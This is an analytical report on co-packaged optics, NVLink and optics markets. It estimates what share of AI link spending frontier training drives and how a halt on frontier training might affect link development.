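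The number of ports that each failure affects matters as much as the failure rate. At 2.6 million hours per failure, a CPO port fails about a fifth as often as a pluggable one at 550,000. But if more than about 3% of CPO failures shut down all 128 ports of a switch, CPO would lose more port-hours than pluggables even if repairs took equally long, and CPO repairs would probably take longer. Patel and colleagues cite a 0.06% rate of failures that technicians can't repair in the field, each affecting 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, though the test was too small to measure such a rare event well.

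Meta has since run a second phase with more than 50 million device-hours. At the Optica forum in March 2026, Alduino said early results again favoured CPO but the data was still evolving. He no longer doubted that CPO works, but asked whether its power savings justify the harder repairs. Laboratory tests also leave out some of the dust, temperature swings and handling that thousands of switches would face in a working data centre.

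The designs differ in how easy they are to repair. In NVIDIA's Quantum-X switch, the engines sit in detachable groups of three. Lockwood counts 18 laser modules for the switch's 144 ports, so a failed laser module affects up to eight ports. In the Spectrum-X switch, NVIDIA solders 36 engines to each package and keeps four of them as spares.

### Production in late 2026

CPO switches are now real products, after some two decades of engineers expecting them soon. The cloud company Lambda put NVIDIA's Quantum-X switches into service alongside GB300 racks in June 2026, according to Lockwood. That month NVIDIA said it had started shipping Spectrum-X CPO switches to selected partners (Focus Taiwan, 2026). By August these switches were in full production, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production*.

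Full production doesn't yet mean high volume. In *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026), TrendForce described Broadcom's Bailly shipments in July as limited and expected the main increase in 2027 and 2028. In January, Patel and colleagues had predicted that NVIDIA would ship only 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches in 2026.

Yield, the share of manufactured units that work, is one of the main obstacles. *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that inconsistent yields had raised fears of further delays. In September, *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) still listed yield among the conditions for large-scale use, along with precise alignment, repairs and the supply of parts. High yield is difficult because each package needs many engines. If attaching each engine to a Spectrum-X package succeeded 99% of the time, all 36 would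 succeed on only 70% of packages. The spares can compensate for a dead engine, but not for an assembly step that damages the package and the expensive switch chip inside it.

TrendForce also warns that CPO competes with AI chips for advanced packaging capacity. If a halt reduced accelerator orders, some of this capacity would become available, so CPO might get easier to make as demand for it fell.

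NPO is a hedge against these problems. 鲍's *NPO* summarises an August SemiAnalysis note that lists NPO's advantages: technicians can replace a failed engine, the failure affects only that engine, and manufacturers can test the engines and the chip separately before combining them. In the industry example above, moving from a pluggable to NPO gives about three quarters of CPO's reduction in electrical loss. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are all promoting NPO. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) reports that analysts expect substantial NPO sales until the end of the decade. The boundary between NPO and CPO is blurred. Patel and colleagues note that purists would class the detachable engines in NVIDIA's Quantum-X switch as NPO.

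Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 vary widely. Li (2026) reported in June that SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for large-scale CPO to 2028 or 2029, and that Morgan Stanley expected shipments of 6 to 7 million optical engines in 2027, compared with the 20 to 30 million the market had hoped for. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028* reported a much higher TrendForce forecast for 2028, which includes both CPO and NPO.

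Such volumes depend on scale-up. A two-layer network of SN6800 switches, with 1.6 Tb/s for each accelerator, uses about 1.7 engines per accelerator. Optical NVLink at Rubin's speed would use nine engines of the same size per accelerator. The 62.9 million engines would be enough for the scale-out switches of 37 million accelerators, or for the scale-up links of 7 million. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) also names scale-up networks, rather than scale-out switches, as the real source of volume. If a halt removed the reason to build domains larger than a rack, CPO would lose most of its expected market, even if every scale-out network adopted it.

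## How to work out who pays for the development

Frontier training's share of demand for new links is the product of three shares: the share of the equipment that goes to AI, the share of the AI part that goes to training, and the share of that training that is frontier training. People who argue that frontier training pays for new links often merge the three. If AI clusters bought every scale-up link, half of those links served training, and half of that training were frontier training, the frontier share would be 25%.

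### How much of the equipment goes to AI

NVIDIA's networking revenue is probably the best public measure of spending on links, though it combines NVLink with InfiniBand and Ethernet. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* puts this revenue at $8.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 162% from a year earlier. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, credited the growth to NVLink in the GB200 and GB300 racks. NVIDIA (2026) reported $14.8 billion for the quarter to April 2026, up 199% from a year earlier, and began to change its reporting categories. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said networking had grown 18% from the previous quarter, which implies about $17.5 billion for the quarter to July.

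| Quarter ending | Data centre revenue | Networking revenue | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | about $62 billion | about $11.0 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $14.8 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $17.5 billion | 20% |

The approximate figures come from the growth rates NVIDIA gave. Networking brought in about $51 billion over the four quarters. NVIDIA reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, so networking would have brought in about $21 billion that quarter if it kept its 20% share.

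These figures overstate spending on scale-up links because they include the scale-out network. They also leave out the NVLink circuits on each accelerator, which are part of the chip and which NVIDIA presumably counts as compute.

*AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* (Buckley, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm LightCounting that puts sales of Ethernet transceivers and CPO at $16.5 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in 2026. The estimate covers only AI clusters and only transceivers of 100 Gb/s or more, not the whole optics market, so it can't show what share of all optics AI buys. NVIDIA also sells transceivers, so the estimate overlaps with NVIDIA's revenue and the two figures should not be added together.

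CPO is still a small part of the $26 billion. At the shipments and prices that Patel and colleagues estimate, the optics in NVIDIA's CPO switches would come to $0.8 to $1.4 billion in 2026, or 3% to 5% of the total.

Other buyers matter much more for ordinary optics than for scale-up links:

- **Supercomputing** is the main exception to AI's dominance of scale-up. NVIDIA (2025) announced seven new systems, including Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. Solstice is for the US Department of Energy. NVIDIA (2026) says another 35 systems are in development in Europe. These machines run scientific simulations, but NVIDIA sells them as AI supercomputers as well. They are also small next to commercial orders. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million NVIDIA GPUs in about two years, 20 times as many as Solstice has.
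- **Ordinary cloud computing** (websites, databases and storage) buys Ethernet switches and transceivers in large numbers. Its servers seldom need to read each other's memory at NVLink speeds.
- **Telecoms companies** buy optics for much longer distances. They share some suppliers and laser technology with AI clusters, so they help to pay for lasers and the factories that make them, but not for optical engines beside an accelerator.

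AI therefore accounts for perhaps 95% to 100% of spending on scale-up links. Its share of spending on optics as a whole is lower, so other customers pay for some of the work on lasers and fibre.

### How computation divides between training, research and serving

NVIDIA's accounts don't answer the second question, because the company doesn't report revenue from training and serving separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). It could hardly do so accurately, since a cloud company can buy a rack for one job and rent it out for another.

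AI companies' own accounts are more useful, but they divide costs by accounting category. Cost of revenue usually includes serving paying customers, and research and development includes training. A company may put the cost of serving free users in either category or in marketing, so two companies with the same workloads can appear to spend very different shares on training.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025, partly from press reports about OpenAI's finances, that the company had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. It estimated that about $5 billion of this, or roughly 70%, went to research and development, including training, and about $2 billion to serving models to users.

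Large internet companies have reported the opposite balance. Google's engineers wrote in 2022 that serving took about three fifths of the energy the company used for machine learning. Meta's engineers reported that year that 70% of the company's AI power capacity went to serving, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Both companies then used AI mostly to rank search results, posts and advertisements for billions of people every day.

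At the other extreme, Madhavan and colleagues write that serving now takes 80% to 90% of "compute cycles". Their paper is about optical links for serving, so a high figure helps their case. It cites a 2025 blog post by Tensormesh, which sells software for cheaper serving, and a 2025 roundup of more than 200 AI statistics by the software company Fullview. Neither company can measure the industry's workloads.

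The 80% to 90% range predates today's chatbots. In 2019, NVIDIA estimated that serving made up that share of machine-learning work. Google engineers cited the estimate in 2021, along with a claim by Amazon's cloud business that serving was 90% of demand. The number on the newer pages may come from these older sources. It could still be about right, but it wasn't measured on today's AI clusters.

| Source | What it covers | Unit | Training and research | Serving |
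|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | about 70% | about 30% |
| Google's engineers | Google, 2019–2021 | Energy | about 40% | about 60% |
| Meta's engineers | Meta, around 2021 | Power capacity | 30% | 70% |
| Madhavan and colleagues | The whole industry | Compute cycles | 10–20% | 80–90% |

Much of the disagreement over how much computing goes to training and research arises because some estimates cover one frontier laboratory and others cover the whole industry. Suppose frontier laboratories use a quarter of all AI computing and devote 70% of their share to training and research, while everyone else devotes 10% of theirs. Training and research then take 17.5% + 7.5% = 25% of the industry's computing and serving takes 75%, even though training and research take 70% at the frontier laboratories.

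The result also depends on the date. OpenAI had far fewer paying customers in 2024 than AI companies have now, so its serving share has probably risen since, unless its research grew just as fast. The choice of units can also change the result a great deal, as it does for reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning belongs to training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. The system repeats this cycle:

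1. The model generates many answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The system copies the new parameters to the chips that generate answers, and the next batch begins.

The first step of reinforcement learning, generating answers, is the same work as serving, since the chips run prefill and decode and benefit from the same links. But no user is waiting for the answers, which are used only to change the model. Spending on reinforcement learning therefore counts as training spending, and as frontier training spending if the aim is a model beyond the best existing ones.

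Generation's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, including the backward pass. If the system trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, of the arithmetic.

However, decode often uses the chips' arithmetic capacity much less efficiently than training does. If generation reaches 5% of peak speed and training reaches 40%, generation takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time for every 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 units of training, or 73% of the total. These utilisation figures are illustrative.

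A laboratory with 100 racks might use 40 for customers, 30 for pre-training and experiments, and 30 for reinforcement learning. If 73% of the reinforcement learning is generation, that generation takes up the equivalent of about 22 racks. The laboratory's work would then be 62% inference if sorted by type, but 40% serving if sorted by purpose.

A laboratory may also run a finished model to write training data, to test a new model, or to help its engineers write code for the next one. All of these use the hardware in the same way as serving. Writing training data clearly counts as training. The coding assistant is harder to classify, because the same engineers would also use it for products.

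### How much of the training is frontier training

Much training has nothing to do with frontier models. Car makers train driving software, banks train models to detect fraud, and social networks retrain their recommendation systems constantly. According to NVIDIA, car makers bought $8 billion of its systems for their own sites in a year, and finance, manufacturing and health care together bought another $7 billion. That is about 5% of its data centre revenue over the same four quarters. NVIDIA is also working with Noetra, a Japanese company, on a site to build open models for agents and robots. Training those models will probably not be frontier training.

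Epoch AI estimated that well under $1 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, general research and unreleased models.

The estimate depends most on how experiments are counted. If only the final runs count as frontier training, it makes up less than 20% of OpenAI's research and development. If experiments meant to prepare a frontier model also count, the share could be 80% or more. The broader definition is better for deciding who pays, because a laboratory that never expected to train a larger model would have little reason to run most of these experiments. The narrower definition is closer to what a regulator could identify by the size of a run.

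Experiments also connect fewer accelerators per job than final runs do. A thousand small jobs can each fit inside one or two racks, even when together they use as much computing as one job across a hundred thousand accelerators. Such jobs support demand for NVLink inside the rack but add much less demand for the network between racks.

### The same racks do both jobs

Kress describes NVIDIA's systems as "fungible for every model and workload". This appeals to lenders, because a rack that one customer no longer needs can go to another. It also makes it hard to define what share of the systems is for training.

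If a rack trains models for one year and then serves them for four, training takes up 20% of its life. But training may have been the whole reason the owner bought the rack when they did. If training moves to the newest racks each year, it accounts for a larger share of new purchases than of total use.

In a fast-growing industry, training and research can account for a much larger share of new equipment than of all installed computing. Suppose they use 25% of installed computing, and the industry doubled its computing in the past year, so half of it is new. If all training and research runs on the new half, it accounts for 50% of the new equipment. The real share is probably smaller, because companies that sell fast answers also want the newest racks. But spending on links goes toward new equipment, so an estimate based only on current use is likely to be too low.

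### Money raised on the promise of future models

A company can also borrow money to buy chips for serving because investors expect it to have better models later. That purchase would still depend on frontier training, even though the chips would do none.

NVIDIA says venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing. That would be about $280 billion, compared with NVIDIA's data centre revenue of $164 billion in the two quarters to July. The AI companies will spend the money over several years, and not all of it on NVIDIA's products, but their customers' payments alone clearly don't finance the expansion.

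NVIDIA finances part of the development itself. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories and recruited six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from other investors. Kress said the laboratories were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. She expected the laboratories NVIDIA backs to account for about a quarter of its business the following year.

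That quarter covers both training and serving, so it doesn't measure frontier training alone. It also isn't an upper limit on what frontier developers buy, because Google trains on its own chips, other developers can finance their own purchases, and the laboratories NVIDIA backs have secured some capacity without its support.

The best way to classify a purchase is to ask whether income from existing models could repay it. A cloud company that rents racks to a bank under a signed contract could probably repay its purchase this way. A laboratory that needs several years of rapid growth to pay its lease may be relying on models that don't exist yet. Kress says that every cloud company's NVIDIA chips are fully in use and that cloud companies have more than $2 trillion of orders still to fill, which suggests strong demand for computing now. But some of those orders come from such laboratories,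 whose ability to pay may depend on future models.

Nobody outside the companies can measure this reliance precisely, so the estimate below keeps it separate from direct use.

### A range for the share tied to frontier training

The share of scale-up spending that goes directly to frontier training is

**A × T × F**

where *A* is the share of scale-up spending that goes to AI, *T* is the share of that spending for training and research, and *F* is the share of training and research aimed at the frontier. Reinforcement learning counts as training. If a fraction *P* of the spending on serving depends on the promise of future models, it adds *A* × (1 − *T*) × *P*.

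| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: scale-up spending that goes to AI | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| *T*: AI part for training and research | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| *F*: training and research aimed at the frontier | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Direct share** | **3%** | **17%** | **48%** |
| *P*: serving that depends on future models | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| **Share including that serving** | **3%** | **30%** | **68%** |

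The low case assumes that serving takes 80% to 90% of computing and counts only final runs as frontier training. It is probably too low, because it leaves out experiments and assumes that training gets no extra share of new equipment.

The high case takes *T* from the upper end of the evidence. Epoch AI's 70% for OpenAI is too high for the whole industry, but the preference for new equipment could push the industry's share of new purchases towards 60%. The high case also counts nearly all of the laboratories' experiments towards the frontier, and half of all serving through its financing. It is possible but requires several generous assumptions at once.

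The middle case raises *T* from the 25% in the example above to 35% to account for new equipment. The value of *F* allows for training by car makers, social networks and others, and for research that isn't aimed at larger models. The value of *P* is little more than a guess.

A separate calculation gives a similar result. Suppose frontier developers, including those NVIDIA doesn't back, account for 40% of scale-up spending. If 60% of their spending goes to training and research, and 70% of that is for the frontier, the direct share is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 17%. The close agreement is partly luck, since both sets of assumptions are imprecise. A direct share of 10% to 30% seems most likely.

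Better figures for *A* would hardly help. With the other inputs held at their middle values, moving *T* across its range changes the direct share from 7% to 29%, and moving *F* changes it from 7% to 27%. The most useful evidence would be a record of how many chip-hours the largest buyers used for each purpose on the racks they bought in the past year.

These percentages apply to scale-up links. The share is probably higher for scale-out networks, where most CPO is sold today, because the largest training jobs depend on them most.

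Seventeen percent of NVIDIA's networking revenue in the quarter to July would be about $3 billion. Its networking revenue grew by almost that much in that quarter alone.

### Who buys the volume and who sets the design

Frontier training could account for a small share of link purchases and still determine how the links are designed. Customers who buy millions of units keep a product profitable, but a supplier may develop the next version because a few demanding customers need it.

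NVIDIA has ample money for development. In the quarter to July, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development across the whole company. If networking earned the company's average gross margin of 75%, it brought in about $13 billion of gross profit, and 60% of that would cover the entire research budget. NVIDIA can therefore afford to develop a new link without frontier training, but it needs enough customers who would pay more for one.

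NVIDIA's optical suppliers have to build factories for parts that few customers buy yet, and they depend more than NVIDIA does on the large orders that optical scale-up might bring. NVIDIA has signed multi-year agreements with three of them, Coherent, Corning and Lumentum, to speed up work on optics. Profits from today's racks, including racks used only for serving, therefore already help to develop the next kind of link.

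Influence over design has probably become less concentrated. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in August 2026 that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, and that several laboratories and many smaller companies were now growing at once. Huang has an interest in making demand look broad, and several frontier laboratories may all want the same thing from a link. However, NVIDIA now promotes Vera Rubin with figures for serving models, such as output per megawatt.

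One way to separate volume from design is to ask, for each feature, which customers would miss it:

| Feature | Who probably buys most of it | Whose needs shape it most |
|---|---|---|
| Faster NVLink inside a rack | Companies that serve models | Training and serving |
| Copper domains of about 72 accelerators | Companies that serve models | Serving at intermediate speeds, and mixture-of-experts training |
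| Optical domains across several racks | Few buyers yet | Training with many small experts, and very long prompts |
| CPO between racks | Operators of large mixed clusters | Very large training jobs |

No company publishes sales by feature, so the entries are judgements based on the technical evidence for training and serving. They suggest that serving could pay for faster links inside a rack, but that frontier training influences multi-rack optical domains and CPO more than its 10% to 30% share of scale-up spending would imply.

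The companies that sell optics are trying to change this. Lightmatter's 2025 study argued for larger optical domains because they speed up training. Its September 2026 study bases the case on serving, and Madhavan and colleagues cite coding agents whose typical request already starts with about 96,000 tokens of context. But faster links added little to total output in Lightmatter's simulation of a live service, so the company will have to find customers who care more about the wait for the first token than about the cost per token.

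## How to check the estimate against earlier changes of buyer

If frontier training directly accounts for only 10% to 30% of spending on scale-up links, the links should have improved at a fair pace before frontier training became a large business. NVLink and CPO are both old enough to check this against. Neither history isolates the effect of a change in buyers, because prices, models and manufacturing changed at the same time.

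### NVLink's start in supercomputing

NVIDIA (2014) announced NVLink in March 2014 as a step towards exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. The main attraction of the link, which NVIDIA had developed with IBM, was a faster path between a GPU and a CPU. insideHPC's *Nvidia Develops NVLink Interconnect for Next-Gen "Pascal" GPUs* (2014) gave the planned bandwidth as 80 to 200 GB/s and said IBM's Power servers would have it first.

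That November, the US government ordered two supercomputers, Summit and Sierra, for its national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Awards $425 Million in Next Generation Supercomputing Technologies* (2014) put their price at $325 million, and NVIDIA's *U.S. to Build Two Flagship Supercomputers for National Labs* (2014) confirmed that both would use NVLink. NVIDIA shipped its first NVLink GPU, the P100, in 2016. Summit and Sierra came into service in 2018 with a total of about 45,000 V100s, the successor to the P100.

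The government also paid for research. CDRinfo's *U.S. Government Awards NVIDIA $8.5M for Exascale Research* (2013) describes a two-year contract for interconnects that could handle 500 million messages per second per node, each about 200 bytes. Software at the time handled a few million per second. This was one of several programmes. The Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* lists four that included NVIDIA, worth $62.5 million, $25.4 million, $99.2 million and more than $260 million, each shared by five or six companies.

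If NVIDIA received $8.5 million from the second programme and an equal share of the others, its total was about $84 million over some eight years, for processors and memory as well as links. Its research budget was about $1.3 billion in 2014 alone, so research contracts can't have paid for most of NVLink. Little of the $325 million can have gone to NVLink either, because it bought complete machines, including IBM's processors and the storage. Supercomputing probably contributed more by being an early, very visible customer.

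Public money mattered more at an earlier stage. *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally, 2025) traces NVIDIA's technology back to university projects that US defence and energy agencies had funded since 1983. Bill Dally worked on several of them before becoming NVIDIA's chief scientist, and his team there developed NVLink. The slides argue for public research funding and so stress its role, but such funding doesn't depend on AI companies' orders.

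The next table shows how NVLink grew. The 2016 figure comes from 32 lanes at 20 Gb/s, which makes 80 GB/s each way.

| Year | GPU | NVLink per GPU, both directions | Yearly growth since the previous GPU | GPUs per domain in NVIDIA's main system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 160 GB/s | – | 8 |
| 2017 | V100 | 300 GB/s | 88% | 8, then 16 from 2018 |
| 2020 | A100 | 600 GB/s | 26% | 8 |
| 2022 | H100 | 900 GB/s | 22% | 8 |
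| 2024 | Blackwell | 1,800 GB/s | 41% | 72 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | 41% | 72 |

From 2016 to 2022, bandwidth grew by 33% a year across four GPUs that NVIDIA had designed before ChatGPT appeared. The first section defines a stall as growth below about 21%, so a return to that earlier average would be a slowdown but not a stall. Without the jump in the first year, though, growth was closer to the threshold, at 25% a year, and in the last two years it was only 22%.

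Domain size didn't grow overall in those six years. The Next Platform explains that it shrank from 16 GPUs in 2018 to eight in 2020 because NVIDIA doubled the bandwidth of each GPU, so its switches could serve only half as many. Total bandwidth was 4.8 TB/s in both cases, with 16 GPUs at 300 GB/s and then eight at 600 GB/s. The big increase in domain size came with the NVL72, after large language models had become the main reason to buy.

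NVLink also kept improving after it lost its best-known customer. The three exascale machines that followed Summit and Sierra all use AMD or Intel accelerators, but NVLink's bandwidth tripled between 2017 and 2022. By then, AI companies had taken over as buyers. The Next Platform says that AI start-ups "desperately needed" the performance of the 16-GPU system. The early record therefore shows that NVLink can improve without very large training clusters, but not whether it can do so without AI training.

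Slingshot, the network in all three exascale machines, is a better guide to what supercomputing buys by itself. Cray developed it partly with money from the same programmes. It's a good scale-out network, but the Exascale Computing Project says such systems take 5 to 10 years to create, whereas NVIDIA now plans a new system every year. De Supinski, Atchley and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment* that all the projects in the largest programme improved the companies' product plans. They helped run the programme, and the public version leaves out proprietary details, so readers can't check how much of that improvement would have happened anyway.

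NVLink was also easier to improve then. Copper could still carry each faster generation of lanes, and makers of ordinary Ethernet switches needed those lanes too, so NVIDIA wasn't alone in developing them.

### The 256-chip system of 2022

In March 2022, NVIDIA offered a way to connect up to 256 H100s, in 32 eight-chip servers, into one NVLink domain. A second layer of switches connected the servers through optical links.

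Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) report in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* that the system never shipped, mainly because the transceivers cost too much. They are outside analysts, but their account fits what NVIDIA did next. For Blackwell, it put 72 GPUs in one rack and connected them with copper.

They estimated that replacing the copper in one Blackwell NVL72 would have taken 648 transceivers at about $850 each, or $551,000 in parts. With NVIDIA's usual 75% margin, a customer would have paid $2.2 million, or about $30,600 per GPU. For a 576-GPU version with copper inside the racks and optics between them, they put the extra parts at $9,700 per GPU and the price with margin at $38,800, and they expected almost nobody to buy it. If the rest of the system costs $60,000 per accelerator, as in the earlier example, that version would have to raise output by 65% to pay for itself, or by 16% if NVIDIA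 took no margin.

Few large training jobs in 2022 could have gained that much, because most leading models were dense and their tensor-parallel groups fitted in an eight-chip server. In the Rail-only study, even the smaller dense model gained less than that from a 256-chip domain. No buyer seems to have explained the decision publicly, so the reasons have to be inferred from prices and the models' technical requirements.

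NVIDIA tried again in 2023 with a 256-chip system built from the GH200, which pairs each GPU with its own CPU. Patel and colleagues say the GH200 sold in low volumes because buyers thought one CPU per GPU was too expensive. Its low sales are therefore poor evidence about the value of a large domain.

AI companies were already spending heavily on frontier training when the H100 went on sale, but they didn't buy optical NVLink. They bought the NVL72 in large numbers once copper made a larger domain affordable. So frontier training creates demand for larger domains, but in 2022 that demand wasn't enough to make customers pay for optics. Customers might pay for them now, because today's mixture-of-experts models gain more from a large domain. The price of the optics has not fallen, though. In January 2026, Patel and colleagues assumed $1,000 for a 1.6 Tb/s transceiver, slightly more than the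 2024 figure.

### Co-packaged optics before the AI boom

In March 2019, Microsoft and Facebook founded a group to write common specifications for CPO. At the time, they needed optics mainly for ordinary cloud services. Converge Digest's *Microsoft and Facebook collaborate on co-packaged optics* says the specifications were to cover the electrical interface, the optical standard, module management and reliability. The group expected the industry to adopt CPO with the 51 Tb/s generation of switches.

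Suppliers built working hardware. Intel, which had already shipped more than 3 million 100 Gb/s pluggable transceivers, demonstrated a CPO switch in 2020. Broadcom's first CPO switch, Humboldt, carried 25.6 Tb/s, half of it through co-packaged optics. Its second, Bailly, reached customers in 2024 and carried all of its 51.2 Tb/s that way. Broadcom's co-packaged bandwidth per switch quadrupled in one generation, although hardly anyone had bought Humboldt.

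Cloud companies kept using pluggables when the 51 Tb/s generation arrived. EconoTimes cites a TrendForce estimate that CPO and NPO sales totaled about $100 million in 2025. That is about 0.6% of LightCounting's $16.5 billion estimate for optics in AI clusters that year.

Patel and colleagues give three reasons besides CPO's harder repairs, uncertain yields and smaller choice of suppliers. CPO lacked the common standards that let buyers choose switches and pluggables separately, its packaging cost more than the optical engines themselves, and pluggables kept improving and were good enough for nearly every use. The last reason probably mattered most, because buyers will accept awkward repairs if they have no alternative. In 2025, the research firm Cignal AI still considered CPO uncompetitive with pluggables, according to Lightwave's *Co-packaged optics deployments will start in 2026, says Cignal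 AI*. It thought large-scale use was three to five years away and would require investment by large cloud companies or NVIDIA.

Development of CPO continued for years without large AI clusters, but buyers did not adopt it. A halt on frontier training might have a similar effect, with new demonstrations and small product runs but too few orders to bring down costs. However, CPO sales were still tiny two years after ChatGPT, so a lack of AI demand can't fully explain their absence before 2022. Cloud companies might also have adopted CPO later for their ordinary traffic, once pluggables reached their limits.

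### The record of optics forecasts

Estimating the effect of a halt requires a forecast of what sales would have been without one. LightCounting's forecasting record shows how uncertain such forecasts are. The table uses reports in IEEE ComSoc's *LightCounting* (2024), Lightwave's *Scale-up networks for AI clusters open new optical interconnect opportunities* and *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*, and C114's *LightCounting：预计2026年以太网光模块市场增长73%* (2026).

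| Forecast made | Year | Forecast change in Ethernet transceiver sales | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2023 | −5% to −10% | Single-digit growth |
| Spring 2024 | 2024 | +40% | +100% |
| Mid-2025 | 2025 | +30% to +35% | About +60%, AI clusters only |
| Mid-2025 | 2026 | +30% to +35% | +73%, forecast in August 2026 |

LightCounting has repeatedly expected growth to return to normal within a year or two. In February 2025, as Buckley reported, it forecast that sales of optics for AI clusters would rise from $5 billion in 2024 to more than $10 billion in 2026, and that growth would slow in 2026 and 2027. In March 2026 it expected sales to grow 60% that year, to $26 billion.

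The forecast error looks larger than it was, because LightCounting seems to have changed what it counts. If sales grew 60% to reach $16.5 billion in 2025, they were $10.3 billion in 2024, not $5 billion. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem. LightCounting first expected sales to double in two years, and now expects them to multiply by 2.56 (1.6 × 1.6). By that measure, the first forecast was about 22% too low.

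Other firms have had similar trouble. In January 2026, Cignal AI (2026) expected sales of optical components for data centres to reach nearly $29 billion by 2029. The next month, it raised its forecast significantly because large cloud companies had announced higher spending.

Forecasts of optics sales depend heavily on the largest cloud companies' capital spending. Buckley reports LightCounting's estimate that optics would account for 3.1% of the five largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 2.7% in 2025. That spending covers training, serving and ordinary cloud services, so even an accurate sales forecast wouldn't show how much of the demand came from frontier training.

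These errors are larger than the effect a halt might have at first. Sales in 2024 were 43% higher than the forecast implied (2.0 ÷ 1.4), while the middle estimate of frontier training's direct share of demand is 17%. If a halt removed that share in a year like 2024, sales could still beat the forecast, so sales figures alone would be a poor way to detect the halt's effect.

A shortage would hide the effect further. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* puts demand for fast data-centre optics about 30% above supply. If supply is 100 and demand is 130, a 17% fall in demand leaves 108, so suppliers would still sell everything they could make.

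But C114 reports that buyers have been ordering the same parts from several suppliers, which inflates that demand, makes shortages look worse and leaves surplus stock when orders fall. LightCounting thinks growth in transceiver sales might fall to 30% or 40% even if the four largest cloud companies' spending growth only slowed from 70% to 50%.

Surplus stock can turn a modest fall in demand into a large fall in orders. Suppose cloud companies install 100 transceivers a month and keep three months' supply, or 300. If they then need 83 a month, they want only 249 in stock and have 51 too many. If they use up the surplus over three months, they order 66 a month during that time, so orders fall by 34% when demand has fallen by 17%.

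Such a drop doesn't have to stop the technology from improving. Faster transceivers still followed after transceiver sales fell in 2019 and after cloud companies cut their spending again in late 2022. But suppliers could expect those customers to return. After a halt with no end date, suppliers might cancel the next generation instead of delaying it.

The market has also become more dependent on AI. In 2021, before the boom, the research firm Yole expected total transceiver sales to grow from $9.6 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2026, which implies about $18.5 billion in 2025 (*Rapid Transceiver Market Growth Ahead*, Optics and Photonics News). Yole later put 2025 sales at $23.4 billion, only 27% more (*AI is redefining the optical transceiver market*, Compound Semiconductor). It now expects $112.3 billion in 2031, with AI training and serving accounting for more than 90%. The rest would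 be at most about $11 billion, close to the size of the whole market in 2020. If AI demand shrank, other customers could support an industry of roughly that size, but not the factories suppliers are building for 2031.

### How far the past applies

One objection to using these cases is that buyers now have designs and standards they lacked in 2019. NVIDIA and Broadcom have CPO switches in production, and Meta has run CPO switches long enough to measure failures. The OIF, an industry standards group, has published a specification for 3.2 Tb/s co-packaged modules. A halt would not erase any of this, so the next buyer would take a smaller risk than Facebook or Microsoft would have in 2019.

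The objection is right about cost and risk, but it doesn't explain why customers would buy. Two of the world's largest optics buyers backed the 2019 effort, and working hardware followed soon afterwards, but customers still preferred pluggables. The OIF module would also need updating for new scale-up links, because its electrical lanes run at about 112 Gb/s, half the speed of the fastest lanes in use today. Cignal AI expects the first large deployments to use proprietary designs anyway. Its *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* found much NPO activity at a major optics conference in 2026 but little clarity about deployment.

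Supercomputing can't replace much of the lost demand. Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity* puts the public and private investment in two new AMD systems for the Department of Energy at $1 billion. NVIDIA's networking business takes in that much revenue in about five days. Government laboratories could still test new links and give suppliers a first customer, as they did for NVLink.

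A more serious weakness is that in most of these cases a larger buyer soon replaced the old one. AI companies took over from supercomputing for NVLink, and AI clusters took over from ordinary cloud services for optics. A halt would remove a large buyer without providing a new one, which is closer to what happened in the telecoms crash of 2001. Suppliers had been developing optical systems at 40 Gb/s per wavelength before the crash, but telecoms companies didn't deploy them widely until the second half of the decade. Optical scale-up could face a similar delay, because it also depends on orders that customers have yet to place. The comparison applies less to copper NVLink, because companies that serve models would still be buying it.

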